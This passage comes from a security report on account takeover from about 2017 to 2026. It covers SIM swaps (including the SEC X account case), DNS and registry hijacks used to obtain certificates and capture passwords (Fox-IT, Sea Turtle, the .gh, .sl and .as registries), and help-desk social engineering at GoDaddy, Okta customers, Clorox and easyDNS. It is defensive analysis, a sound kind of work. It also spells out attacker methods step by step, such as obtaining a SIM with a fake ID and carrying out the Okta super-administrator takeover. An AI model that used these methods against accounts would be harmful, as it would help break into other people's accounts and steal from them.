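| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing |

The three large carriers all asked for a PIN first, but a caller who failed could try an easier check, and passing one check was enough. The easier checks relied on payments and calls, which an outsider can arrange without access to the account. Amazon's agents had made the same mistake in Honan's case when they accepted a detail the caller had planted. At Tracfone and US Mobile, the assistants never passed a check, and their nine successes came from agents who skipped the checks, which the carriers' software allowed.

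Lee and colleagues described their results as a lower bound, since real attackers often know more about the victim. But the results cover prepaid accounts, which made up only about 21% of US mobile connections, and most companies presumably pay for phones on contract. The team could open only one contract account at each of the three large carriers, and found tentative signs that checks on those accounts were stricter. Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, said the study showed that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed, in remarks quoted on Lee and colleagues' project page. The study supports that figure only for prepaid accounts at these five carriers in 2019. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

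The researchers also tested what an attacker could do with a stolen phone number by signing up at 145 websites that offered text-message codes as a second factor and going through each site's sign-in and recovery procedures. On 83 of the sites, the recommended or compulsory settings would let in someone who had both the password and the phone number. On 17, the phone number alone was enough, because the site accepted one text message to reset the password and another as the second factor. Thirteen of the 17 used this combination by default or recommended it. Users could also end up with it unknowingly, because some sites enrolled them in text-message codes without notice, even when they had chosen a stronger method.

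Lee and colleagues reported the problem to all 17 companies, and nine did not fix it. The sample excluded sites that required payment or a business contract, so it was mostly services that anyone could join. In the published paper, the researchers also examined sign-in products from three vendors that sell to companies and concluded that two of them gave users too little control over the balance between security and convenience.

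### The SEC's account on X

A company or government agency can have excellent internal security and still keep an important account on a consumer service. On 9 January 2024, an unauthorized person used the official X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to announce that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the agency disowned the post.

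The attackers had first found out who was the authorised user of the phone line linked to the account. They sent Eric Council, a 24-year-old in Alabama, a picture of an identity card with that person's name and Council's face on it, as the Justice Department's *Guilty Plea in Hacking of the SEC’s X Account* describes. They also sent him what purported to be the person's date of birth and social security number. Council printed the card, took it to an AT&T store in Huntsville and asked for a replacement SIM. He then bought an iPhone at a nearby Apple store, put the SIM in it, received the reset codes for the X account and sent a photograph of the code to the others. Afterwards he returned the phone for a refund.

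Lee and colleagues had recommended that carriers let customers block SIM changes requested by phone, so that any request would have to be made in a store. ICANN's committee had also treated in-person checks as a stricter standard that email checks should aim for. Council passed an in-person check using a fake ID made with a portable card printer. Impostors do take more risk by appearing in a store, and investigators did find Council. In May 2025, a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, about as much as he admitted earning from SIM swaps, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*.

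The false post went up at 4:11 p.m. Fifteen minutes later, staff warned the public from the chairman's official X account, and at 4:42 they posted a correction from the hijacked account. The SEC (2024) said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached its internal systems. It also disclosed that the hijacked account had no multi-factor authentication at the time. X's support team had switched it off in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble getting into the account, and it stayed off until after the attack.

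The missing second factor was careless, and many people took it to be the main failure, but whether it would have stopped the attack depends on its type. The staff made their request after X had made text-message codes a paid feature, as Axios' *SEC says "SIM swap" attack behind recent social media hack* (2024) pointed out, so the SEC may well have been using those codes. If they went to the same phone number, Council would have received them along with the reset codes. An app or hardware key would have been a real obstacle, provided that X's recovery process still required it after the password reset.

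### Rules for carriers

The FCC began work on rules against SIM swaps and port-outs in September 2021, partly because of the Princeton study, and adopted them in November 2023. *New rules for SIM change and number port out requests* (2023), a guide by the law firm HWG, lists the main duties. Carriers must authenticate a customer securely before moving a number to another SIM or carrier, and must have a process for failed authentication attempts. They must also notify the customer of a request, offer a lock on the account, train their staff and keep records. The rules cover prepaid and contract customers, and also apply to resellers.

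These duties closely match the faults the Princeton team found. The requirement about failed attempts, for example, addresses callers who failed the PIN check and moved on to an easier check. Like a transfer lock on a domain, the account lock can stop a stranger's request only if the carrier carefully checks who is asking to remove it.

According to the official notice by the FCC (2023), the rules took effect on 8 January 2024, the day before Council walked into the AT&T store, except for several provisions on collecting information. The notice delayed those indefinitely because they needed a review by the White House budget office. Carriers had until 8 July 2024 to comply with the rest. On 5 July, however, the FCC granted a request from industry associations and waived compliance with all of the rules until the budget office finished its review and the FCC published a new date, according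 to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). It is unclear whether the FCC had published that date by late 2026, so a company cannot safely assume that its carrier is bound by the rules.

Carriers may have improved anyway. In November 2026, T-Mobile announced that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022, and that phishing attacks that captured its employees' logins had fallen by 99% (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). T-Mobile has a strong incentive to fix the problem, because it paid $33 million over a single swap that cost a customer $38 million in cryptocurrency. A 99% fall would be a large improvement even if the company's count missed some cases. But the figures cover only one carrier, and attackers have to deal with whichever carrier their target uses, which was AT&T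 in both the Cloudflare and SEC attacks.

The FCC's rules would not obviously have helped Prince either, because they govern the transfer of a number to another SIM or carrier, and his number was never transferred. His phone rang normally throughout the attack, while the messages went to somebody else's voicemail.

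## DNS changes used to read mail and obtain certificates, 2017 to 2026

In the Cloudflare attack, the intruder used email to reach a customer's DNS. From 2017 on, other attackers did the reverse, changing a domain's DNS to read its mail and collect its users' passwords. Their victims included a security company, several governments in the Middle East and, in 2026, Google.

### From a DNS record to a password

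An attacker who controls a domain's MX record can request password resets and read the reset emails, but the owner is likely to notice when the old password stops working. An attacker who wants to stay hidden does better to capture the existing password by intercepting traffic between users and a sign-in page on the company's own domain, such as mail.example.com.

An *A record* gives the numerical address of the server behind a domain name. An attacker who changes it can send the company's users to a different machine, but the browser warns them if that machine has no valid certificate, the cryptographic credential that ties a server to a domain name.

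Certificates come from companies called certificate authorities, or issuers. For a *domain-validated certificate*, an issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain, not who the applicant is. The applicant may have to publish a DNS record, answer an email sent to the domain or put a file on its website. Somebody who controls the domain's DNS can do all three. *CA/Browser Forum* (Ristic, 2026), an article by the chief scientist of a firm that sells certificate monitoring, points out that anyone can request a certificate for any domain.

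With a valid certificate, the attacker's server can relay the real sign-in page, record what people type and pass it on to the real service. Users see the right address and no warning. *ED 19-01*, an order from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that the danger continues after the redirection ends. The owner can restore the DNS in an hour, but the captured passwords work until somebody changes them.

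This attack also weakens hardware security keys. A key normally protects against an imitation sign-in page because it responds only to the domain where the user registered it. When the attacker controls that domain, the imitation page can use the correct address, and the attacker can relay the key's response to sign in as the user. This works only for services on the hijacked domain. If employees sign in at their identity provider's own address, an attacker who has taken over the company's domain cannot impersonate the sign-in page.

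### The attack on Fox-IT

Fox-IT's *Lessons learned from a Man-in-the-Middle attack* (2017) describes an attack of this kind on the company itself, a Dutch security firm. The target was ClientPortal, a website where Fox-IT exchanged files with its customers. The published timeline, in local time, runs as follows:

- 16 September 2017: Somebody begins scanning Fox-IT's systems for weaknesses. Its security team treats the scans as background noise.
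- 19 September, 00:38: The attacker, who has a valid password for Fox-IT's registrar account, changes the DNS records for fox-it.com.
- 02:05 to 02:15: For at most ten minutes, the attacker diverts Fox-IT's email to an outside provider and uses it to prove control of the domain to a certificate issuer.
- 02:21: The attacker now has a certificate and points ClientPortal's address at a rented server abroad, which forwards the traffic to the real site.
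- 07:25: Fox-IT discovers that its nameservers have changed, restores them and changes the registrar password.
- 12:45: Old DNS answers may still be in circulation, so Fox-IT turns off the text-message codes that ClientPortal requires. Nobody can now finish signing in, and the attacker has no obvious sign that Fox-IT knows.
- 20 September, 15:38: ClientPortal is fully working again.

According to Fox-IT, the interception lasted 10 hours and 24 minutes. Nine users signed in during that time, and the attacker captured their passwords and twelve files, three of them confidential to clients. The attacker could not sign in again with the passwords alone, because ClientPortal also required a code. Fox-IT could give exact figures because it records all traffic on its network.

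Fox-IT could not reconstruct the ten minutes of email that went directly to the other provider, bypassing its network. Those ten minutes were the more dangerous part for account recovery. The attacker apparently wanted only a message from a certificate issuer, but could just as easily have requested reset links for outside accounts registered to fox-it.com addresses. Fox-IT's recordings would not have contained the emails with those links.

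The registrar password was strong, but Fox-IT had not changed it since 2013 because hardly anyone used it. The company had chosen its registrar 18 years earlier and was surprised to learn that the registrar still did not offer two-factor sign-in. Fox-IT found no evidence that the password had come from its own systems, and strong evidence that the attacker had obtained it by breaking into one of Fox-IT's service providers.

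Fox-IT recommended using a DNS provider that has no control panel and makes every change manually, since nameservers rarely change. This would have stopped an attacker who had only a password. But it also relies more on the provider's staff, and thieves took sex.com and Hushmail by deceiving registrar staff.

### DNSpionage and Sea Turtle

Fox-IT noticed the change to its DNS in just under seven hours. Similar hijacks of government domains in the Middle East and North Africa had begun by early 2017, but researchers did not publicly connect them until late 2018 and early 2019.

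CrowdStrike's *Widespread DNS Hijacking Activity Targets Multiple Sectors* identified 28 organisations in 12 countries whose domains had been hijacked, the earliest in February 2017. It did not name a culprit. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) took the internet addresses of the attackers' servers from that report and looked them up in historical DNS data. It found more than 50 companies and government agencies whose DNS the attackers had compromised in the last few months of 2018, in countries including Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. One of the hijacked names was mail.gov.ae, which handles email for Emirati government offices. KrebsOnSecurity attributed the hijacks to the group behind *DNSpionage*, a campaign that Cisco's security research team, Talos, had described in November 2018.

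In April 2019 Adamitis, Maynor and colleagues at Talos reported a second campaign, which they called *Sea Turtle*. It had compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries since about January 2017. They were highly confident that a state was behind it and that it was separate from DNSpionage.

These counts can't be added together because the reports overlap. At least three server addresses in CrowdStrike's report also appear on the Talos list for Sea Turtle. KrebsOnSecurity started from CrowdStrike's addresses, so some of the hijacks it attributed to DNSpionage probably belonged to Sea Turtle.

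Sea Turtle's main targets were foreign ministries, military organisations, intelligence agencies and large energy companies. The attackers often reached them through firms such as registrars, telephone companies and internet providers. They got into networks with phishing emails or well-known software flaws, one of which dated from 2009. Then they changed the target's NS records for between a couple of minutes and a couple of days. In some cases, they set the false DNS answers to expire after one second, to leave few traces on victims' computers.

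The attackers' servers recorded each user's password and then passed the user to the real service, and the only sign was a brief delay. The attackers also impersonated the sign-in systems for *VPNs*, which let employees reach a company's internal network from outside. They could then enter the network with a genuine password, which left almost no evidence for defenders to find. In 2013 HD Moore had contrasted the change to the New York Times' nameservers with a real intrusion, but Sea Turtle used the same kind of change as the first stage of its intrusions.

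The attackers also targeted organizations higher in the DNS hierarchy. They compromised Netnod, a Swedish non-profit that runs internet infrastructure, and altered one of its DNS records to capture the passwords of people who administered domains under .sa, Saudi Arabia's country domain. In March 2019 they went after Cafax, a small Swedish consultancy where one consultant managed part of Netnod's DNS, probably to regain access to Netnod. They also gained access connected with .am, Armenia's country domain. According to Adamitis and colleagues, this would have let them hijack any .am domain. Talos called this the first known case of spies compromising a registry.

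The attackers continued after their activity was publicized, and SecurityWeek later reported new targets in Greece, Cyprus, Sudan and the United States, including think tanks, international charities and at least one airport.

Talos recommended registry lock and argued that the attackers could not have redirected these domains if more country-code registries had offered the lock. That is plausible for the attacks that went through a registrar. But a registry lock is a setting in the registry's own system, so it cannot be relied on when an intruder has broken into the registry's systems.

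### The US emergency directive

The hijackers had also tampered with the domains of several US government agencies. On 22 January 2019 CISA ordered civilian agencies to respond, in what CISA (2019) described as its first emergency directive. Agencies had ten business days to complete three tasks:

1. Check that the public DNS records of all their domains pointed to the intended places.
2. Change the password of every account that could alter those records.
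3. Add multi-factor authentication to all of those accounts, or explain to CISA why they could not.

Within the same period, CISA would begin sending each agency lists of newly issued certificates for its domains. The fourth task was to monitor those lists for certificates the agency had not requested. Agencies had to report by 5 February that they had completed the tasks. From 6 February, CISA's director would contact the senior officials of agencies that had not finished.

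The second and third tasks covered registrar accounts, the control panels of outside DNS hosts and the agencies' own DNS software. CISA exempted the .gov registrar, which already required a second factor, and local access to systems protected by other controls, such as physical security. Accounts that already had multi-factor authentication did not need new passwords. To comply, an agency had to identify every account that could change its DNS, and Fox-IT's experience suggests that some of those accounts would have been forgotten for years.

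The order did more to prevent new hijacks than to deal with earlier ones. It required agencies to check only their current records, so they would not have noticed a hijack that had lasted ten minutes the previous autumn. Agencies had to change the passwords of their DNS accounts, but not the email and VPN passwords that employees might have typed into an attacker's page. Talos advised any organisation that suspected an attack to reset every password on its network.

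### Certificate logs

The lists that CISA sent to agencies came from *Certificate Transparency logs*, which are public, searchable records of issued certificates. The logs make it hard for an attacker to keep a certificate secret, though they don't prevent the attacker from getting one. After it was attacked, Fox-IT recommended monitoring these logs.

The logs are useful only to a domain owner who knows which certificates to expect. CISA told agencies that they needed a complete inventory of their domains and a way to tell whether someone inside had requested a given certificate. In a large organisation, one central team often can't tell, so CISA advised letting the teams that ran each service check its certificates. Owners also need to check the logs quickly. CISA's reports went out weekly, but the attacker at Fox-IT started using the certificate within minutes of getting it.

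### CAA records and DNSSEC

A *CAA record* is a DNS record in which a domain's owner names the issuers that may grant certificates for it. Issuers have had to obey these records since September 2017, the month of the attack on Fox-IT. An attacker can often still get a certificate by applying to one of the named issuers.

A newer extension closes that gap by letting the owner also name a customer account at the issuer and the kind of check the issuer must use. The issuer must then refuse a stranger who applies from a different account, even if the check would have succeeded. Some issuers already support this, and in May 2026 the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers set the rules for certificates, voted to require support from March 2027, as Ristic reports.

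CAA records are stored in the DNS, so anyone who can edit a domain's records can delete the CAA record, or replace it with one that permits the certificate they want. They can remove or change any account restriction in the same way.

DNSSEC protects DNS answers, including CAA records, against forgery in transit. The domain's nameservers sign their answers with a key, and the registry publishes and signs a fingerprint of that key. The receiver can check these signatures up to the root of the DNS. For years, however, the Forum's rules did not require issuers to do so. An attacker who could interfere with traffic between an issuer and a nameserver might therefore have forged the answers the issuer relied on, even for a signed domain.

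CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) has required issuers since 15 March 2026 to validate DNSSEC, where a domain uses it, when they look up CAA records and when they check control of a domain through the DNS. Twenty-five issuers voted for the ballot, none voted against it and one abstained. The browser makers Apple and Mozilla also supported it. The Forum's *Ballot SMC014* (2025) set a matching rule, from the same date, for CAA lookups by issuers of email certificates.

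Most domains don't use DNSSEC, so the rule does nothing for them. The ballot described adoption among domains with web certificates as "fairly low" and predicted that most lookups would be unaffected. Ristic wrote in May 2026 that adoption was still far below what it should be, and blamed the difficulty of designing and running DNSSEC. He still argues that prominent websites need it. If a signed domain has a CAA record that names one account and allows only checks through the DNS, an attacker can no longer get a certificate by tampering with the network between the issuer and the domain.

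This is a real improvement against someone who controls only the network. Someone who can change the domain's settings is in a much stronger position:

| What the attacker controls | DNSSEC | CAA record | Certificate logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network between issuer and nameserver | Lets the issuer reject forged answers | Blocks other issuers and accounts, if DNSSEC protects the record | Reveal a certificate |
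| The DNS host login | Usually no help, since the host signs the altered records | The attacker can edit it | Reveal a certificate |
| The registrar login | The attacker can usually replace or remove the fingerprint | The attacker's nameservers can leave it out | Reveal a certificate |
| The registry | The attacker may be able to do the same for any domain under the ending | The attacker's nameservers can leave it out | Reveal a certificate |

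If an attacker with the registrar login removes the fingerprint, the domain looks like one that never used DNSSEC. The issuer then has no signatures to validate and can proceed under the rule. DNSSEC can still stop a careless attacker, because changing the nameservers without removing the fingerprint makes the check fail. The logs are the only one of the three that someone who has taken the domain cannot control, but the attacker can already use a certificate by the time it appears in them.

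### Two compromises in Togo

In late 2017 attackers showed that they could obtain certificates without going through a domain's owner or registrar. Cater (2017) started a discussion on a Mozilla mailing list, *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, after noticing that Firefox had blocked many new certificates for names under .tg, Togo's top-level domain, including one for google.tg. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated issuer, had granted most of the certificates.

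The company that ran the registry confirmed to Let's Encrypt that attackers had used a flaw in its public-facing software to reach the registry database. The attackers had changed the NS records of some domains and then passed the issuers' checks. The registry dated the start of the problem to 1 November, but it may have begun earlier. Another issuer, Comodo, had been rejecting applications for certificates under Togo's government domain, gouv.tg, until 25 October, when many began to succeed. Comodo issued certificates covering about 170 names there, although its representative acknowledged that the government might have been setting up new websites. Mozilla settled on 25 October to 10 November as the likely period of the problem.

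Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for .tg on 1 November and resumed two weeks later, after the registry said it had fixed the problem. People on the mailing list disagreed about what to do with badly run registries. One contributor, Nick Lamb, wrote that issuers could refuse to serve domains under those registries, or browsers could stop trusting those domains. Alternatively, he wrote, everyone could leave the matter to the registry, which would have a reason to improve because nobody would pay for a worthless name.

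The incentive does not seem to have been strong enough in Togo. *Add attacker-controlled google.tg certificates to OneCRL*, wthayer's report on Mozilla's bug tracker, records that attackers again obtained certificates for google.tg and amazon.tg in August 2019. The report first described the Google certificate as "misissued", but a participant had this changed to "attacker-controlled". The issuer, Sectigo, had checked control of the domain and found no CAA record. The rules required only these two checks, so Sectigo did not have to find out who owned google.tg.

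### Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa

The same thing happened on a larger scale in September 2026. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), published on 6 October, disclosed that attackers had compromised the country-code endings .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). They had changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations' domains. Google's own systems were not involved.

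Google did not list the domains, but The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) found 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains in the public logs. Let's Encrypt had issued 11 and ZeroSSL had issued one.

| Ending | Certificates logged | Number for Google and YouTube | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 22 September | 2 | 26 September |
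| .sl | 25 September | 6 | One on 26 September, five on 1 October |
| .as | 27 September | 4 | 1 October |

Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* reports the same domains and dates from a separate search of the logs. A Let's Encrypt employee confirmed that the organization had issued and revoked certificates for Google and YouTube.

The Hacker News had searched for only a few names, so its count was a minimum. The Australian publication iTnews compared the logs with the list of certificates that Chrome had blocked and counted 32 unauthorized certificates, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. One came from Cloudflare's certificate service and covered a domain connected with another large technology company. Nobody had independently reproduced the count when CircleID reported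 it, but the method is sensible, and Google said that the victims, which it did not name, included leading global brands and widely used online services.

The attackers got most of the certificates for each domain ending within about 90 minutes. Several were *wildcard* certificates, which cover every name directly under a domain, so a single certificate for google.com.gh would also work for a sign-in page at any address directly under it.

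Revocation was much slower. According to the times listed by The Hacker News, certificates were revoked between about 34 hours and more than six and a half days after they appeared in the logs. The whole interception at Fox-IT had taken less than half a day. Three of the revocations came on 26 September, the day before the certificates for .as appeared and before the week in which Google said it had learned of the hijacks. It is unclear who requested these three revocations, but any warning either did not reach American Samoa's registry in time or did not help.

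Chrome blocked the certificates through an emergency list that Google can send directly to browsers, and Google asked the issuers to revoke them to protect everyone else. Arntz (2026), in *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate Google and other services*, quotes Google's warning that it could not be sure it had found every affected domain, and that Chrome's measures did not reliably protect users of other browsers. The certificates prove that the attackers were able to impersonate these sites, but not that anyone entered a password on a fake page.

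Google said it had no reason to think the issuers had done anything wrong. They had checked who controlled the domains, and at the time the attackers did. By then, issuers had been required for six months to validate DNSSEC. They still issued the certificates, presumably because the domains did not use DNSSEC or the attackers had changed the fingerprints along with the nameservers.

### Precautions that depend on the registry

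The toy example in the first section left out the registry. With it, the line for domain control becomes:

Domain control = registrar login OR registrar support OR registry compromise

Under the original recovery rule, an attacker who compromises the registry can therefore get into the administrator account without compromising anything else. The company could have a hardware key on its registrar account, a registrar whose staff are never fooled by impostors, registry lock, DNSSEC and a strict CAA record, and still lose its domain. Some of these measures protect accounts the attacker doesn't need to enter, and the attacker can change or override the rest from inside the registry. Google has far more security staff than almost any other registrant, yet its domains under these three endings were as exposed as everyone else's. The risk exists under every ending, including .ai, Anguilla's country-code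 ending, which many AI developers use.

A registrant can still limit the damage by watching certificate logs. In *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*, Mascellino (2026) relays Google's advice to do this for every domain a company owns, including regional and unused ones. Unused domains are easy to forget, but an attacker can host a convincing sign-in page on google.as whether or not Google uses the domain much.

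Google also recommended CAA records that name a specific account, while acknowledging that they can't stop an attacker until the owner recovers the domain. Issuers may reuse a successful domain check for some time, so an attacker could keep obtaining certificates even after the recovery. Once the owner restores a strict CAA record, issuers must refuse those requests. Google said it would also work to shorten certificate lifetimes and the time for which issuers can reuse a check.

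If the sign-in page is on the provider's own domain, a compulsory hardware key keeps an attacker inside the registry out of the administrator account, just as it keeps out anyone else who hijacks the company's domain. A recovery address under a different top-level domain would also keep the reset message from that attacker, but the account would then depend on a second registry, over which the company has no more control than over the first.

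## Support staff persuaded to reset an account, 2020 to 2026

The attackers who obtained certificates for Google's domains in September 2026 first had to compromise three registries. Taking over a single domain or administrator account can be much easier, because support staff can usually hand over control of it. From 2020 on, impostors got into registrar accounts and corporate identity systems through support staff, in at least one case bypassing a hardware key.

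### Why a support desk can remove a hardware key

Cloudflare, which sells domain registrations, says the fundamental problem of registrar security is that the employees who know the password eventually leave, while the domain stays with the company. People also break phones and lose two-factor keys. ISNIC, the registry for Iceland's .is domains, has a standard fee of €80 for checking a contact's identity by hand after the loss of a two-factor key, compared with €48 a year for the domain itself (*Prices*, 2026).

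To help these customers, a support agent needs a tool that can set a new password, change the email address on an account or remove a second factor. The service requires a hardware key only if the account has one registered, and the agent can delete that registration.

This undermines the safest rule in the toy example, under which recovery reset only the password and the administrator still needed the key. If the support desk can remove the key, the rule contains another OR:

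Second factor = hardware key OR support desk

An attacker then needs only the password and a cooperative agent to get into the account. If the same desk also resets passwords, the attacker doesn't need the password either. A spare key doesn't prevent this, because the caller is only pretending to have lost a key.

### GoDaddy employees, 2020

On 30 March 2020, a crude text message replaced the homepage of escrow.com, a site that brokers transactions between strangers, for about two hours. KrebsOnSecurity reported that an attacker had phished an employee of GoDaddy, the world's largest domain registrar, and used the employee's access to change escrow.com's DNS records. The attacker also obtained certificates for the domain. GoDaddy said the compromise of the employee's account may have affected five other customers.

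The attacker could read the notes that GoDaddy's staff had left on escrow.com's account. According to one note, certain important changes required a call to a particular number and spoken approval. The attacker called the number, apparently expecting to reach someone at GoDaddy, but reached escrow.com's general manager. He kept the attacker talking for more than an hour and recorded the call. The note had not prevented the DNS change, either because it did not cover such changes or because nothing in GoDaddy's software enforced it.

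A second series of attacks began around 13 November. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) confirmed two victims, both in the cryptocurrency business:

- **Liquid**, an exchange, said GoDaddy had transferred control of its account and domain to the attacker, who changed the DNS records and took over several internal email accounts. The attacker then got into part of Liquid's infrastructure and reached its document storage.
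- **NiceHash**, a mining service, found on 18 November that someone had redirected its web traffic and email. Its founder, Matjaz Skorjanc, said the attackers used the incoming mail to try password resets at other services, including Slack, where staff chat, and GitHub, where developers keep code. They reached nothing important, he said, because NiceHash noticed almost immediately.

In 2020, thieves who had taken control of Liquid's domain used it to get into the company's email and then its own systems. The thieves who took NiceHash's domain that year tried to do the same. Most observers had treated the 2013 theft of nytimes.com only as the loss of a website.

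NiceHash also had trouble getting help because GoDaddy's phones and email were down that night. GoDaddy blamed the outage on planned network maintenance. NiceHash froze its customers' funds for about 24 hours until it had confirmed that its domain settings were back to normal.

KrebsOnSecurity searched historical DNS data for GoDaddy domains whose email had moved that week to the provider the NiceHash attackers used, and named three more firms, Bibox, Celsius and Wirex, as possible victims. None of the three replied. Companies also switch email providers for ordinary reasons, so the match alone is weak evidence of an attack.

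GoDaddy acknowledged that a "limited number" of employees had fallen for social engineering in November, but would not say how. In March, the server behind the false escrow.com site had also hosted a fake GoDaddy sign-in page, which suggests that the attackers phoned employees and got them to type their own logins into it. If so, the attackers used the support agents' tools themselves and did not have to impersonate a customer. Hardware keys for the agents would then probably have stopped them, while stricter questions for customers would not.

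### Calls about super-administrators

In the summer of 2023, callers tried a similar approach on the IT help desks of companies that used Okta, one of the largest identity providers. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) warned that several US customers had reported callers asking their help desks to reset all second authentication factors on highly privileged super-administrator accounts.

The callers seemed to already have the password, or to be able to tamper with the company directory that checked it, so only the second factor still kept them out. Okta does not describe what proof of identity the help desks asked for.

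What the attackers did next explains why one reset could expose the whole company:

1. They signed in to the super-administrator account from a device and internet address that it had never used before.
2. They gave other accounts more powers or reset the second factors of other administrators. In some cases they removed the requirement for a second factor altogether.
3. They connected a second identity provider, which they controlled, to the company's own. Companies make such connections after a merger, so that new colleagues can sign in with their old accounts.
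4. They changed a username at the second provider to match a real employee's, and then opened the company's applications as that employee.

The last step does not require the employee's password or key. An intruder can also keep access after the company takes back the stolen super-administrator account, because the false identity provider remains connected until somebody finds and removes it.

Okta advised help desks to check callers visually. It also suggested that a line manager approve the request before anyone reset a factor, as Waldman reported for TechTarget. Both checks depend on the agent following the procedure even when the caller is impatient. A week after its first warning, Okta advised restricting the help desk's permissions so that agents can't reset highly privileged administrators. This is more dependable because it works even if a caller persuades the agent. The company then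 needs at least two super-administrators who can reset each other, or it will end up asking the provider to restore its access.

Waldman's article also links to a later report in which Okta said attackers had used social engineering against two casino companies, Caesars and MGM.

### Clorox's suit against Cognizant

Clorox, which makes cleaning products, suffered a serious cyberattack in August 2023. On 22 July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the contractor that had run its help desk, for $380 million plus punitive damages. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025), the desk had handled passwords and multi-factor authentication since 2013. Its agents were supposed to verify callers through MyID, an internal Clorox system, and notify the relevant staff after every reset.

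Clorox alleges that Cognizant's agents did not authenticate the attacker, although Clorox had given Cognizant "straight-forward procedures" (complaint, quoted in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*). Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the complaint includes three partial transcripts in which the intruder asks for password resets and the agents comply. In one, the caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent offers to provide it. The agents apparently did not ask for an employee number or a manager's name.

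The transcripts are excerpts that Clorox chose for its lawsuit. If they are accurate and complete on this point, the caller did not have to prove anything. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) notes that the 19-page complaint is also partly redacted. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it had reasonably performed. Even if the resets happened, they may not have caused all the damage, and the $380 million figure is Clorox's own.

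Asking for a manager's name would have been a weak check anyway. In 2020, the FBI and CISA had warned that phone attackers compiled dossiers on a company's employees from social media, recruiting tools and public background checks. MyID might have been a better check, but the agents allegedly did not use it. Lee and colleagues had found the same weakness at two small phone carriers.

### The eth.limo hijack

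On 17 April 2026, somebody impersonated a customer of easyDNS, a Canadian firm that registers domains and hosts DNS. The customer was eth.limo, a free gateway to sites named in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory kept on the Ethereum blockchain. Ordinary browsers can't open names ending in .eth, so people add ".limo" and go through the gateway, which serves about two million names. eth.limo (2026) published the timeline, in US Eastern time:

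- 17 April, about 19:07: The attacker poses as a member of the eth.limo team and gains control of its easyDNS account.
- 18 April, 02:23: The attacker changes the domain's nameservers to Cloudflare's. Automatic alarms wake the team because the service is down.
- 03:57: The attacker changes the nameservers again, to Namecheap's.
- 07:49: easyDNS gives the account back and restores the original nameservers.

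The team learned of the hijack more than seven hours after losing the account, and only because its website stopped working. If the attacker had kept the site running and changed the mail records, the team would not have had that warning.

Parameter reports that the impostor started what looked like an ordinary account recovery. Mark Jeftovic, easyDNS's chief executive, wrote under the headline "We screwed up and we own it" that this was the first successful social engineering attack on a customer in the company's 28 years, after countless attempts. He did not explain what the impostor had to prove, and easyDNS was still investigating how the attack had worked.

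Bortzmeyer (2026), in *Détournement du nom de domaine eth.limo*, checked eth.limo's timeline against historical DNS data and found the false nameservers within about ten minutes of the times eth.limo gave. He found the attacker's website, a convincing copy of the real one, still running two days later. Few people had reached it, because the domain used DNSSEC. The attacker had not changed the *DS record*, the registry's fingerprint of eth.limo's real signing key, so DNS servers that check signatures returned an error instead of the false address.

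eth.limo attributed this to the attacker's lack of its signing keys, which is only part of the explanation. In *Hijacking of eth.limo*, a message to a mailing list for DNS operators, Bortzmeyer wrote that "the hijacker could have changed the DS but he forgot". DNSSEC worked, but the attacker had the means to switch it off.

The attacker's copy of the site also had no certificate. eth.limo argued that issuers would have had to refuse one, because the rule requiring them to validate DNSSEC had taken effect a month earlier and their lookups would have failed. That seems right for any issuer that followed the rule, as long as the DS record stayed in place. Bortzmeyer thought the attacker hadn't requested one. The public logs of issued certificates can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include refused requests.

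eth.limo said it knew of no harm to users. Bortzmeyer pointed out that neither company had mentioned registry lock, and that a colleague had found no sign that the .limo registry offered it.

### What happens when the attacker removes DNSSEC

Five months earlier, on 21 November 2025, attackers redirected the websites of Aerodrome and Velodrome, two cryptocurrency exchanges, to copies designed to empty visitors' wallets. Incrypted's *Aerodrome and Velodrome Published Report on NameSilo Hack* (2025) reports the exchanges' preliminary finding that the attackers had removed DNSSEC before redirecting the domains and had bypassed a control that required several people to approve a change.

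Blockaid, a security company whose customers include wallet providers, reported that the DNS change happened at 20:11 UTC and that it first detected malicious transactions at 21:31. Visitors had little warning during those 80 minutes. The exchanges estimated that users lost about $700,000, while Halborn, another security company, estimated more than $1 million.

The two sources also describe the cause differently. The exchanges blamed an internal compromise at the registrar NameSilo, which could mean that an outsider broke in or that an employee was involved. Halborn called it an insider threat. Neither version involves a deceived support agent, so the case does not show how well identity checks work. But a dishonest employee has the same tools as a deceived one, and questioning the caller will not stop an employee who is working with the thief.

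### Steakhouse Financial and OVH

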